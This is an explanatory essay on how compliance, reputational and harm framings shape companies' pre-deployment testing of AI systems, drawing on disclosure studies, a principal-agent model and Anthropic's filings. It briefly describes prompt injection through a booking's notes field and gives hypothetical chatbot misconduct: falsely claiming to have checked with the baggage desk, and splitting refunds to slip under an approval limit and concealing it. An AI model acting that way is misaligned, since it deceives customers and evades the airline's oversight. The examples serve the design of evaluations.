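# How compliance and brand-risk framings of AI safety shape what companies test before deployment

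## What can be tested before release, and how risk is framed

Pre-deployment evaluation means testing an AI system's behaviour or abilities before a company releases or uses it. Some tests check whether a chatbot insults customers, while others check whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon. What a company tests for depends partly on whether it takes "safety" to mean obeying the law, avoiding bad publicity, or protecting people from harm. Work on legal and reputational risks may draw effort away from tests for the gravest harms, or it may give the company tools and skills that make those tests easier.

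### The tests, for one chatbot

Suppose an airline puts a customer-service chatbot on its website. The chatbot answers questions about fares, looks up bookings, and changes or refunds tickets through software tools that the airline has connected to it. It runs on a general-purpose language model that the airline rents from a frontier developer, one of the companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The airline is the deployer, the company that uses a model in a product. The chatbot has many failure modes, which are particular ways it can go wrong.

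The most familiar checks are content and fairness tests, which look for offensive or false output, unequal treatment of groups, and leaks of personal data. A tester might ask for the same refund in fluent and broken English and compare the answers. Researchers already build such variation into benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). *CAST* (2026), a paper on training agents that use software tools, describes τ-trait, a benchmark that simulates customers with different personas in retail, airline, telecom and telehealth settings and has fairness among its aims.

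In a security test, the tester plays the attacker. They might hide an instruction in text the chatbot will read, such as a booking's notes field, telling it to send another passenger's details. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

Companies can also test reliability before release, since a chatbot that handles a refund correctly one day may get the same refund wrong the next. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) proposed twelve measures of reliability in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. To measure consistency, they run each task several times, take the share of successes p, and score the task (2p − 1)². A chatbot that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, because both are predictable. One that succeeds half the time scores 0. Other measures cover rephrased requests ("end my plan" for "cancel my subscription"), broken tools, and whether the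 system's stated confidence matches its record. Across 15 models, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They deliberately left rule violations out of the overall average, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the other 1% would still average well.

The remaining tests concern the model more than the product. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers check whether a model could seriously help someone cause mass harm, for example through biological weapons or cyberattacks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the major developers run these evaluations before release to decide whether their models need further safeguards. Anthropic had no definite evidence that Claude Opus 4 had reached the relevant threshold, but it added such safeguards because it could not rule this out.

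A misalignment evaluation tests whether a model pursues aims that its developer or user did not intend, for example by deceiving, cheating on tasks or exceeding its authority. The airline's chatbot could do this in quite ordinary ways, such as by telling a customer that it has checked with the baggage desk when it has not, or by splitting one large refund into several small ones that each fall below an approval limit.

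### What the developer can test and what the deployer can

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call the developer's work on a model's general capabilities "upstream" safety, and the assessment of a product in its context of use "downstream" safety. In their example, a humanoid robot needs different controls in a care home, where it may come into contact with frail people who move unpredictably, than in a factory, where the danger is mostly to maintenance staff. Similarly, only the airline knows its chatbot's tools, its own refund rules and the customers who write in, so only it can find out whether the chatbot quotes the right fare to a passenger flying to a funeral. The developer can run content, security and reliability tests too, but it runs them on the model alone or on hypothetical products.

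The airline largely cannot test for dangerous capabilities. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) reviewed what outside evaluators can learn at different levels of access. They argue that someone with only the commercial version of a model cannot evaluate it reliably, because its guardrails can hide what the model can do, and query limits can keep the sample too small for statistical significance. Such a test also comes after the developer has decided to release the model.

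Anthropic's current models illustrate the difficulty. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards; organisations with a beneficial use in those fields can apply for Mythos. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article about the earlier Claude Fable 5, describes the automatic filters that independent testers encountered. These screened every prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI model engineering, and a flagged prompt got either a refusal or an answer from a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. An airline that put biology questions to a chatbot of this kind would therefore be testing the filter, or the wrong model. It could usefully learn that the filter works, but not what somebody could do with the model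 after getting past it.

A developer can test a model without its usual refusals. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (a system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests, results and safeguards), Anthropic reported testing such a "helpful-only" variant on influence campaigns. The variant scored within the range that the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test used simulated targets instead of people and strong models already score near its ceiling. Full access therefore does not guarantee a clear result, but a company deploying the model, such as an airline, could not run this test without it.

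Both the developer and the airline are responsible for testing for misalignment. The developer can run a model through many invented situations and compare it with earlier models, as Anthropic does in an automated audit of behaviour. The airline cannot do much of that, but it controls the chatbot's permissions and keeps the logs. It can set a refund limit, stage a complaint that only a larger refund would settle, then compare what the chatbot did with what it told the customer.

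### Three framings of the same failures

A company that frames safety as compliance worries about breaking a law, contract or standard. One that frames it as brand risk worries about public embarrassment and lost trust or sales. One that frames it as harm worries about harm to people, whether or not the company suffers for it. One company may well hold all three framings at once, in its legal department, press office and engineering teams. The table ranks the chatbot's failure modes as the airline might plausibly see them. The case is invented and the rankings are judgements, so a real airline could disagree with several of them.

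| Failure mode | Compliance framing | Brand-risk framing | Harm framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks another passenger's data | High | High | High |
| Invents a refund policy | High | Medium | Medium |
| Leaves out a notice that the law requires | High | Low | Low to medium |
| Swears at a customer | Low | High | Low |
| Gives worse service to people with poor English | High where discrimination law applies | Low until somebody compares | Medium |
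| Exceeds its refund limit and conceals it | Medium | Low | Low, rising with the chatbot's powers |
| Gives serious help with a biological weapon | Low unless a law or contract covers it | Low until it happens | Low for the airline, high for the developer |

Framing safety as compliance can change how a company tests as well as what it tests for. In *CXBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a bank customer who disputes an unauthorised transaction. Two AI agents file the same dispute and leave identical bank records, but only one gives the customer a notice that a US rule, Regulation E, requires in that situation. A tester who checked only the final record would pass both. Yu and colleagues therefore wrote 53 "rule cards", each linking a regulation to the evidence that should appear in the conversation, and ran seven models through 120 customer-service tasks in six regulated fields.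 The agents reached the right result in 69.3% of 840 runs, but they both reached it and followed the required process in only 13.8% of all runs. About four in five of the apparently successful runs therefore failed the benchmark's process criteria, which Yu and colleagues distinguish from a legal finding. An airline concerned only with its brand would have little reason to build such a test, since few customers notice a missing disclosure.

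The compliance ranking also changes whenever the law does. From 1 January 2027, businesses in California must try to connect a chatbot's customer to a person within 15 minutes, or else call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). Being stuck in a chatbot loop is just as bad for an airline passenger the day before the law takes effect, but the airline's lawyers have a reason to ask for a test only once it applies. Invented policies have risen in the ranking in the same way. In Moffatt v. Air Canada, the airline tried to disown its chatbot's wrong advice by calling the chatbot a separate entity. The Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and Air Canada had to pay, as The AI Downside's *When an AI Tool Harms You, Who's Actually Liable?* (2026) recounts. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers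 all holding businesses responsible for chatbot answers that sound like policy but are not.

Under a harm framing, the risk that comes first depends on the company. If anyone can reach the same model elsewhere, an airline's chatbot adds very little to the danger of biological weapons, so an airline manager who cares only about harm should worry about passengers' data first. The model's developer should put biological weapons first, because its model underlies a great many products and nobody downstream can do the test for it. A deployer's neglect of dangerous-capability evaluations is therefore weak evidence that it does not care about harm.

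### Risks to people and risks to the institution

The distinction between harm and legal or reputational risk is older than AI testing. In *A theory of risk colonization*, Rothstein, Huber and Gaskell (2006) distinguished societal risks, which are threats to members of society and their environment, from institutional risks, which are threats to the organisations that regulate those dangers or to the legitimacy of their rules and methods. They were writing about government regulators. If the distinction is applied to a company such as an airline, a leak of passenger data is a societal risk to the passengers, and the resulting fine and headlines are institutional risks to the airline. Compliance and brand-risk framings both concern institutional risks.

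The two kinds of risk affect each other. Pressure for transparency and accountability exposes the limits of what a regulator can do, and once people record and publicise its failures, the regulator itself is at risk. Managing that risk changes how it sees the original dangers. In a summary for the magazine Risk&Regulation (2006), Rothstein suggested that fear of a front-page exposé may increase regulators' attention to a problem, while a lack of public interest may reduce it. He noted that some local authorities had taken down hanging flower baskets although the baskets had caused no accidents. But he also thought the wish to avoid blame can benefit the public by pushing regulators to make more robust decisions.

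Two years earlier, Michael Power, a professor of accounting, had made a gloomier argument in a lecture to accountants, *The Risk Management of Everything* (Power, 2004). Auditors' primary risk is that a client's financial statements contain a material error. Power argued that auditors had come to think also of a secondary risk, that of financial and reputational losses to themselves. He saw the same shift in other professions and in government. He expected accountants and lawyers to send the authorities a wave of "defensive" reports under new money-laundering rules, and he noted that university teachers wrote such bland student references that employers hired consultants to find out what had been left out. Power didn't blame individuals, since it is rational for each to protect themselves. But he thought organisations end up with well-documented procedures while people have less attention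 left for the primary risk.

Power's example of the oil company Shell shows that reputational damage can bear little relation to harm. In 1995 Shell planned to sink the Brent Spar, a disused installation in the North Sea. It had calculated that this was the least environmentally harmful option, but it had not persuaded the public, and a boycott of its petrol stations cost it money. A company that learns from such an episode will put effort into how its choices look.

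Power conceded that the distinction between primary and secondary risk can look artificial for companies whose assets consist mostly of their reputation, because for them the secondary risk is the primary one. In *Reputational risk as a logic of organizing in late modernity*, Power, Scheytt and colleagues (2009) later treated concern for reputation as pervading how organisations work and what they attend to. The 2004 lecture describes cases and a mechanism but does not measure how much attention anyone lost. Applied to AI, the mechanism implies that companies will favour tests that are easy to document and hard to criticise. It does not show whether they would have run the other tests if nobody had asked for documents.

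### A model with two kinds of test

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) examined a dispute over whether schools should pay teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills that standard exams measure and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the exams miss. In the model, the effect on unmeasured teaching depends on whether putting more effort into one kind of teaching makes effort on the other harder or easier.

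A version with two tasks fits a company's testing. Let t1 be the effort that goes to tests which outsiders reward, whether the outsiders are customers, regulators or journalists, and let t2 be the effort that goes to other tests. Each unit of t1 brings the company b1 and each unit of t2 brings it b2. The second reward need not be money; it can stand for the managers' own wish to know. The cost of the effort is

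(t1² + t2²)/2 + g·t1·t2, with g between −1 and 1.

This form is common in classrooms, and *Problem Set 2* by Georgiadis gives students the same function with different letters. The squared terms mean that each additional unit of one kind of testing costs more than the last. When g is positive, doing more of one kind of testing raises the cost of the next unit of the other, and when g is negative, it lowers that cost.

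The company chooses t1 and t2 to get the most from b1·t1 + b2·t2 minus the cost. At the best choice, one more unit of either kind of testing costs exactly what it brings in:

b1 = t1 + g·t2

b2 = t2 + g·t1

The upper equation gives t1 = b1 − g·t2. Putting this into the lower one gives b2 = t2 + g·b1 − g²·t2, and therefore

t2 = (b2 − g·b1)/(1 − g²).

By symmetry, t1 = (b1 − g·b2)/(1 − g²). These formulas hold when g is strictly between −1 and 1 and neither formula gives a negative effort. The denominator is then positive, so a rise in b1 lowers t2 if g is positive and raises it if g is negative. For example, b2 could stay at 0.8 while b1 rises from 1 to 1.4, perhaps because a scandal has made customers ask about offensive output.

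| | b1 | t1 | t2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0.5 (the tests compete for staff and time) | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| | 1.4 | 1.33 | 0.13 |
| g = 0 (no interaction) | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| | 1.4 | 1.40 | 0.80 |
| g = −0.5 (the tests share tools and skills) | 1.0 | 1.87 | 1.73 |
| | 1.4 | 2.40 | 2.00 |

With g = 0.5, the other tests shrink by two thirds. This is crowding out, which means that more of one kind of testing causes less of another than there would otherwise have been. With g = −0.5, the other tests grow even though their own reward has not changed. The rewarded tests are then a complement to them, which means that more of one kind causes more of the other. In the crowding-out case, total effort still rises from 1.20 to 1.47, so a company could truthfully announce that it tests more than ever while its other tests were disappearing. If b1 reached 1.6, the company would stop doing the other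 tests entirely.

Holmstrom and Milgrom focused on the choices of whoever sets the rewards. Suppose a regulator can measure t1 but not t2, and a further unit of each is worth B1 and B2 to the public. Leaving aside risk and measurement error, their result implies that the best reward for the visible tests is B1 − g·B2. If B1 and B2 both equal 1, the regulator should offer 0.5 when g is 0.5, and 1.5 when g is −0.5. Uncertainty about g therefore makes it unclear whether the regulator should reward visible tests at less or more than B1. Their other remedy is to give the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to someone else. A separate team with its own budget for dangerous-capability evaluations would follow that advice, and should bring g closer to zero.

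### Finding out which case holds

The algebra doesn't determine whether g is positive or negative. If a small team does all the testing in the last two weeks before release, every extra customer questionnaire takes hours from other work, and g is positive. If an airline has built simulated customers and a log of every tool call to check for required notices, the same log will also show when a chatbot exceeds its refund limit, so g may well be negative for that pair of tests. But the log doesn't help with testing for biological weapons risks, which requires biologists and a model without its filters. So g can differ between pairs of tests within a single company, and the only way to determine it is to look at what companies do.

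Crowding out is hard to identify from which tests a company runs. Suppose the airline runs hundreds of content tests and no dangerous-capability evaluation. It might never have run one anyway, because it lacks the access and may see no benefit in the result. In the model, set b2 to zero and g to 0.5. Effort cannot be negative, so t2 is zero whether b1 is 1 or 1.4, which means the reward for content tests did not cause the gap in testing.

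To show crowding out, we have to compare what a company did with what it would have done without the outside pressure. Staff hours for each kind of test at the same company before and after a new law or scandal would be good evidence, especially alongside those of a similar company that the law or scandal did not affect. If both kinds of testing grew, we need the same comparison before calling them complements. The visible tests may have made the others cheaper, or managers may have come to care more about both in the same year, in which case b2 rose on its own.

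## Which AI risks companies disclose

Companies rarely publish how many staff hours they spend on each kind of test, but they publish a good deal about the AI risks they face. Outsiders can use annual reports, ethics principles and stock-market filings to compare which risks hundreds of companies are willing to name. These documents are much weaker evidence of what a company tests before release.

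### What the largest companies acknowledge

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and a random 100 of the next 900. They collected 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company, and searched them for passages about AI. A language model then matched the passages to 24 types of risk from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that combines earlier lists of AI risks, and human reviewers checked the result for every company. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it publicly recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it did so in one sentence and described no response.

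Even by this lenient standard, 32% of the largest 100 companies and an estimated 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged no AI risk. The table pairs some of the risks with the kinds of tests for them. The pairings are approximate, and Saeri and colleagues did not make them.

| Kind of test | Risk | Largest 100 | Largest 1,000 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content and fairness | Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% |
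| | Loss of privacy | 26% | 11.6% |
| | False information | 16% | 8.8% |
| | Toxic content | 9% | 1.8% |
| | Unequal performance across groups | 4% | 1.3% |
| Reliability | Lack of capability or robustness | 18% | 3.6% |
| Security | AI security vulnerabilities | 15% | 2.4% |
| Dangerous capabilities | Weapons and cyberattacks (people using AI for them) | 35% | 16.1% |
| | Dangerous capabilities (AI systems having them) | 4% | 0.4% |
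| Misalignment | AI misalignment | 2% | 0.2% |

Companies name discrimination far more often than dangerous capabilities or misalignment, but not all the other content and fairness risks rank high. Only 9% of the largest companies mention toxic content, a well-known source of embarrassing publicity, which is hard to explain if fear of bad publicity decides what they write. Companies mention unequal performance, where a system is less accurate for some groups than for others, as rarely as dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues give the example of a hospital whose skin-cancer model works less well on darker skin, which a fairness test would look for. A general remark that AI may amplify society's biases counts as discrimination instead, and a company can write one without having measured anything.

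The 35% for weapons and cyberattacks probably includes many companies worried about hackers breaking into their own networks, because the category covers anyone who uses AI to write malware or develop weapons. A bank with that worry would test its own defences rather than test an AI model for dangerous capabilities.

Among the 100 largest companies, Saeri and colleagues looked separately at 13 that develop general-purpose AI models. Eleven of them (85%) acknowledged discrimination and two (15%) acknowledged misalignment. These companies build the models, so they can't explain the gap by saying, as an airline could, that misalignment is partly another company's responsibility. However, Saeri and colleagues classify general-purpose development as the main AI role of only three of the 13: Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Alibaba. The others include Apple, Samsung and China Mobile.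 OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek are missing because they were not listed on a stock exchange when the sample was drawn up.

### Severity and acknowledgement

Saeri and colleagues checked whether companies name the gravest risks, using a companion survey of 272 experts on AI risk. Over three rounds, the experts judged how severe the harm from each risk was likely to be between 2025 and 2030. They rated five risks most severe: dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics (racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety), weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged competitive dynamics or concentration of power.

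The comparison across all the risks uses Spearman's rank correlation, rho. Rank the risks by severity, rank them again by how many companies acknowledge them, and let d be the difference between a risk's two ranks. Without ties,

rho = 1 − 6·Σd²/(n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of risks. Identical orders give 1, exactly opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give a value near 0. Saeri and colleagues found −0.16 for 23 risks (they left out AI welfare because of problems with the survey data). If we ignore ties, that value means that a risk's places on the two lists typically differ by about ten, as against a little over nine for lists with no relation to each other.

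The estimate is imprecise because there are so few risks to rank, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.54 to 0.28. The data are compatible with companies favouring milder risks, with no relationship, or with a weak preference for naming severe ones, so they do not show that companies avoid severe risks. A close match between disclosure and severity is very unlikely, since even at 0.28 a risk's places in the two rankings would typically differ by about eight. The severity ranking consists of forecasts about harms that have mostly not happened, so a company could reasonably dispute it.

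Two other comparisons suggest that companies write more about the harm AI may do to them than about the harm they may do to others. The experts had rated how vulnerable each sector was to each risk on a scale from 1 to 5, taking into account how much its companies would themselves be harmed. Each additional point was associated with a rise of 7.4 percentage points in the chance that one of the largest 100 companies acknowledged the risk. The experts had also rated how responsible different kinds of company were for addressing each risk, partly by how far they cause the harm, but Saeri and colleagues found no apparent relationship between these ratings and disclosure. Part of the first result may arise because information companies, which belong to one of the most vulnerable sectors, name more AI risks of almost every kind.

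### Financial and double materiality

Securities law gives companies a reason to focus their disclosures on risks to themselves. In the United States, companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission must describe their material risks in public filings, and they can be liable for misleading statements. Under this standard, called financial materiality, a risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the company's shares. Under impact materiality, a company would have to disclose risks to the people its activities affect, even if those risks don't affect its finances. Double materiality requires companies to disclose both kinds of risk.

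Defenders of financial materiality argue that serious harms to others eventually lead to fines, lawsuits or lost revenue for the company, so its filings cover them anyway. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested this argument for AI in *Whose Risks Count?*. They gathered 9,001 incidents in which AI had caused harm and 18,229 SEC filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. They sorted both into the 24 risk types that Saeri and colleagues used. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare what the company disclosed before and after the incident.

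Two incidents from November 2024 show how the matching worked. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Alphabet's filings before and after the chatbot incident both disclosed a type of risk that matched it, but neither disclosed one that matched the harm to the Turkish sites.

For half of the 1,901 incidents (950), the company did not disclose that type of risk before or after the incident. In another 845 cases the company disclosed it both before and after, and in 99 only afterwards. Disclosure varied widely with the kind of harm. Company filings disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, in which an AI system makes errors, breaks down or is compromised by an attack, but for only 2% of social system harms, which damage the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution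 of power.

This gap also appears within individual companies, so it isn't explained only by some companies disclosing more than others. Alphabet had disclosed the risk type beforehand for 66% of its system failures and none of its social system harms. Microsoft's figures were 60% and none. When Allmendinger and colleagues randomly shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents in the same year, they found that 29% of social system harms would have had prior disclosure by chance, compared with the actual 1%.

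The size of the gap depends on how finely one sorts the risks. With seven broad categories instead of 24 types, the share of social system harms that go undisclosed falls from 98% to 58%, while the share for system failures stays at 33%. Allmendinger and colleagues defend the finer sorting by arguing that the broad one would count a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers as disclosure of harm to the whole information ecosystem. That is a good reason, but the 2% disclosure rate for social system harms depends on the finer sorting.

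Allmendinger and colleagues argue that companies disclose the harms that somebody can make them pay for. A person whose data leaks can complain, sue or leave, but hardly anyone has an individual claim when disinformation harms a whole society. The wording of the filings fits this account. In 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents that involved failures or limits of AI systems, the relevant passages named only the company as the victim, through liability, lost revenue or damage to its reputation. However, the researchers could not observe the actual costs, so some of the undisclosed harms may also have been expensive for companies.

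If the explanation is right, governments can change which risks are material without changing the definition of materiality. Fining companies for a harm to the public makes that harm a financial risk to them. The EU's AI Act, for example, allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for the AI practices it prohibits.

The incident study is less informative about catastrophic risks because it starts from harms that have already happened. It cannot show whether a company failed to warn of a catastrophe that has not occurred. For those risks, the better evidence is that few companies in the survey by Saeri and colleagues mention them.

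### From disclosure to testing

The risks a company discloses may not show which risks it tests for and which it neglects, as the history of cybersecurity disclosure suggests. Earlier research had found that companies' statements about cybersecurity risk were associated with later breaches, so the statements were informative to investors. In 2011 the SEC issued guidance on disclosing such risks. According to research that Allmendinger and colleagues cite, companies then disclosed them regardless of their exposure, which weakened the association and made each disclosure less informative.

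The share of companies in the incident study whose filings named any AI harm rose from 13% at the end of 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, to 57% in the third quarter of 2026. Disclosure of many risk types rose at about the same time. Companies began disclosing a type of risk on 972 occasions, only 6% of which followed an incident of that type at the same company within the previous year. Companies seem to have responded mainly to the general discussion of AI. As a result, the share of incidents whose risk type went undisclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. This drop does not necessarily mean that companies learned anything new about their own systems.

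Companies often disclose AI risks in vague terms. Allmendinger and colleagues counted the sentence "AI algorithms may be flawed" in Microsoft's filings as disclosing the type of risk behind the Bing chatbot's false statements. In a sample of 94 incidents they had matched to filings, almost half of the valid matches relied on similarly general statements. Companies rarely made the wording more precise after an incident. In 845 cases, the company disclosed the relevant type of risk both before and after the incident. It left the passage unchanged in 45% of these cases and made only unspecific revisions in another 44%.

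A company can disclose a risk without testing for it. For example, an airline could warn shareholders that its chatbot might treat customers unfairly without comparing how it answers customers who write in fluent and broken English. Saeri and colleagues found that 71 of the largest 100 companies reported some measure to reduce AI risks, but that companies rarely said which risk a measure addressed. Readers of an annual report therefore usually cannot tell whether "testing" means testing for bias, security holes or deception.

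A company can also test for risks it does not disclose. Saeri and colleagues deliberately excluded model cards and other documents about individual models, where developers usually report their tests, because they were studying companies' general statements about risk. Since the major developers do evaluate dangerous capabilities before release, some of the 13 in the survey could have run such evaluations and published the results in documents the survey did not count. The 2% and 4% are shares of companies that acknowledge a risk in their corporate documents, and the share that tests for it could be higher or lower.

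The gap is better evidence of how companies frame safety than of attention to some risks crowding out attention to others. Adding a sentence to an annual report takes little effort, so a company that writes about discrimination can easily write about misalignment too. The choice of risks suggests that the people who write these documents, often with lawyers, see misalignment as somebody else's problem or as too remote to matter to investors, though the engineers may see it differently.

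Disclosure rules can still affect what companies do. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research that found fewer injuries at US mines after their operators had to include safety records in financial filings. Saeri and colleagues cite another study, in which British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers once they had to report them. Both rules required companies to publish results, whereas a statement that AI might discriminate contains no result that could later embarrass a company. Saeri and colleagues want companies to report on a standard set of AI risks, with additions for their sector and role, and to state which measures address each risk. That would make untested risks easier to identify, although a company could still describe a poor test in flattering terms.

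### Anthropic's filing

Both studies leave out unlisted developers. This matters because, as Allmendinger and colleagues note, OpenAI alone is linked to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. Anthropic began to fill this gap on 26 October 2026, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell shares to the public for the first time. An S-1 must describe the risks of investing in the company, and Anthropic's came to include a risk that hardly any listed company mentions.

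The risk is that AI speeds up the development of more capable AI. Anthropic's published safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets a threshold for this. As Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, one way to meet the threshold is for capabilities to advance as far in one year as they would in two at the baseline pace, with automated research plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the difference. The policy applies if Anthropic observes or expects this doubling of pace.

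Zinner compared three versions of the relevant paragraph. In October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November, it amended the prospectus to add that this had already happened and that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a second amendment that it had determined that it had met the threshold. It based this determination on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

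Very few listed companies revise their filings so specifically. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues studied led a company to revise a risk passage to refer to the particular technology, product or harm. Companies preparing to sell shares file amendments more often than established ones, so the comparison somewhat favors Anthropic. Liability may also have played a part in the change from "we may not notice" to "we have not always noticed". A careful securities lawyer would ask for that change, because describing a risk as hypothetical after it has occurred can mislead investors. The SEC has settled charges of this kind with Facebook, Pearson and Altaba, the former Yahoo.

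The filing does not prove that Anthropic discloses out of concern for the public. The cover page of *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This duty resembles double materiality, but it concerns how the company is run, and what the filing must disclose still depends on what matters to a reasonable investor. The acceleration matters to that investor too. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which examines the October version, Mowshowitz (2026) identified AI that improves AI as the core of the business plan and reported Anthropic's claim that it would lose to its rivals without it. In the prospectus, Anthropic uses as a selling point the same development that it describes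 as a danger in its safety policy. Mowshowitz also thought that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger to make Anthropic sound as much like a normal company as possible.

Still, this disclosure was based on a specific assessment. Anthropic had defined a threshold, tracked its rate of progress and let METR, a nonprofit evaluator, review its analysis. METR calculated that the figures in the unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, just short of the doubling that Anthropic had set as its threshold. On 6 November, four days before the second amendment, Cotra (2026) interpreted METR's published findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Investors can check much less of this than METR could. Anthropic redacted some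 of its forecasts for future models, and Zinner points out that the filing does not specify which models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects or when.

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day before the second amendment, Anthropic states that it does not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it calls the assessment uncertain. This is compatible with the filing, which concerns the company's whole course of research rather than a single model. But someone who read only the system card would not have learned that Anthropic was about to declare the threshold met. Two days after the amendment, Zinner could find no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

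## Inside corporate responsible-AI programmes

The people who write a company's filings rarely test its products, so researchers studying this testing usually interview the engineers, designers and managers who do it. Companies tend to call this work "responsible AI", a term that covers fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of this work.

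The researchers started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases for terms such as "fairness", "harm" and "red teaming", and followed citations until they found nothing new. They included peer-reviewed papers published between 2018 and August 2025 that drew on contact with people who work on AI in industry.

Most of this evidence is what practitioners told interviewers. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the papers, with 27 participants on average. Only three papers reported observing people at work, and two ran controlled experiments. Most participants worked in the United States or Europe, and only nine papers included anyone from Asia. People who agree to an interview about responsible AI probably care about it more than their colleagues do. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, although their conclusions about large companies are not flattering.

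Most of the studies concern older kinds of machine learning, such as models that score loan applicants, which is a bigger limitation for the question of crowding out. Deng and colleagues recommend that researchers study OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind next. The review shows how a company comes to test for fairness well, badly or not at all, but it offers little on how fairness tests affect dangerous-capability evaluations.

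### Fairness testing before and after 2023

In the early studies, many participants had never tested a model for fairness. When companies did test, it was usually because of a public incident or because one employee kept pushing for it. Some developers discovered biases "by happenstance". Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), as summarised by Deng and colleagues, found employers telling staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful biases. This brand-risk framing gives staff no reason to look for biases that the press is unlikely to notice.

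Framing AI safety as compliance did not reliably lead to better testing. In finance, recruitment and healthcare, where discrimination and privacy laws already applied, companies often formally required fairness testing but seldom supported it systematically or assigned people with the skills to do it.

Deng and colleagues see a change in studies published after 2023. Specialists told Smith and colleagues (2025) that they had built dedicated pipelines for fairness tests. Voria and colleagues found that testing had become "habitual" for some developers, especially where employers encouraged them to learn free toolkits that calculate fairness measures, such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360. Many teams now check their training data for bias, and consider which groups a system might harm, while they are still deciding what to build.

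In a 2023 study by Balayn and colleagues, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they had picked to argue that the model was fair. For example, a hypothetical bank's model assesses 100 applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 60 people would repay a loan and the model approves 48 of them. In group B, 30 would repay and it approves 24. It approves nobody else. One common measure, equal opportunity, compares approval rates among the people who would repay, which are 80% in both groups. Another, disparate impact, compares approval rates among all applicants, which are 48% in group A and 24% in group B. If the team calculates both measures but reports only equal opportunity, its managers won't learn that the model approves group A applicants at twice the rate of group B applicants.

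Practitioners mostly blame a lack of time and staff. More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Teams often have to work to the product group's timetable, and in two recent studies this limited them to surface-level checks for bias. Several practitioners feared that their work was turning into a "check-the-box" exercise. The complaint seems to be about how little each test reveals, since the number of tests has clearly grown.

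### What wins a budget

Practitioners who want more staff have learned which arguments persuade their managers. Legal risk is a powerful one, especially in companies where compliance departments already have influence. It can work even before a law takes effect, because managers start writing policies and hiring people when they expect questions from regulators. Customer demand also helps. In two of the studies, work on explaining models' decisions gained support once customers visibly wanted it, which they can show through a vendor questionnaire. Many practitioners also appeal to long-term profit, arguing that responsible AI protects the brand and keeps customers' trust.

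Four surveys in the review asked practitioners to rank concerns such as privacy, fairness and transparency, and privacy came top in all four. Deng and colleagues link this to the influence of privacy law. Fairness ranked high in two of the surveys and lower in the others. This pattern is consistent with practitioners prioritising concerns that carry legal costs, although privacy might matter most to them for other reasons.

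Practitioners in many studies thought that these arguments from profit were more likely to produce superficial compliance than real change. Metcalf, Moss and boyd described companies that adopted fairness tools mainly for public relations, and later researchers found companies applying ethical practices only where these suited the business. Deng and colleagues also cite older research by Edelman on American personnel departments. Edelman found that when discrimination law was vague, companies set up procedures that courts accepted as evidence of good faith, even if the companies treated their employees much as before. Waldman later found something similar in corporate privacy programmes.

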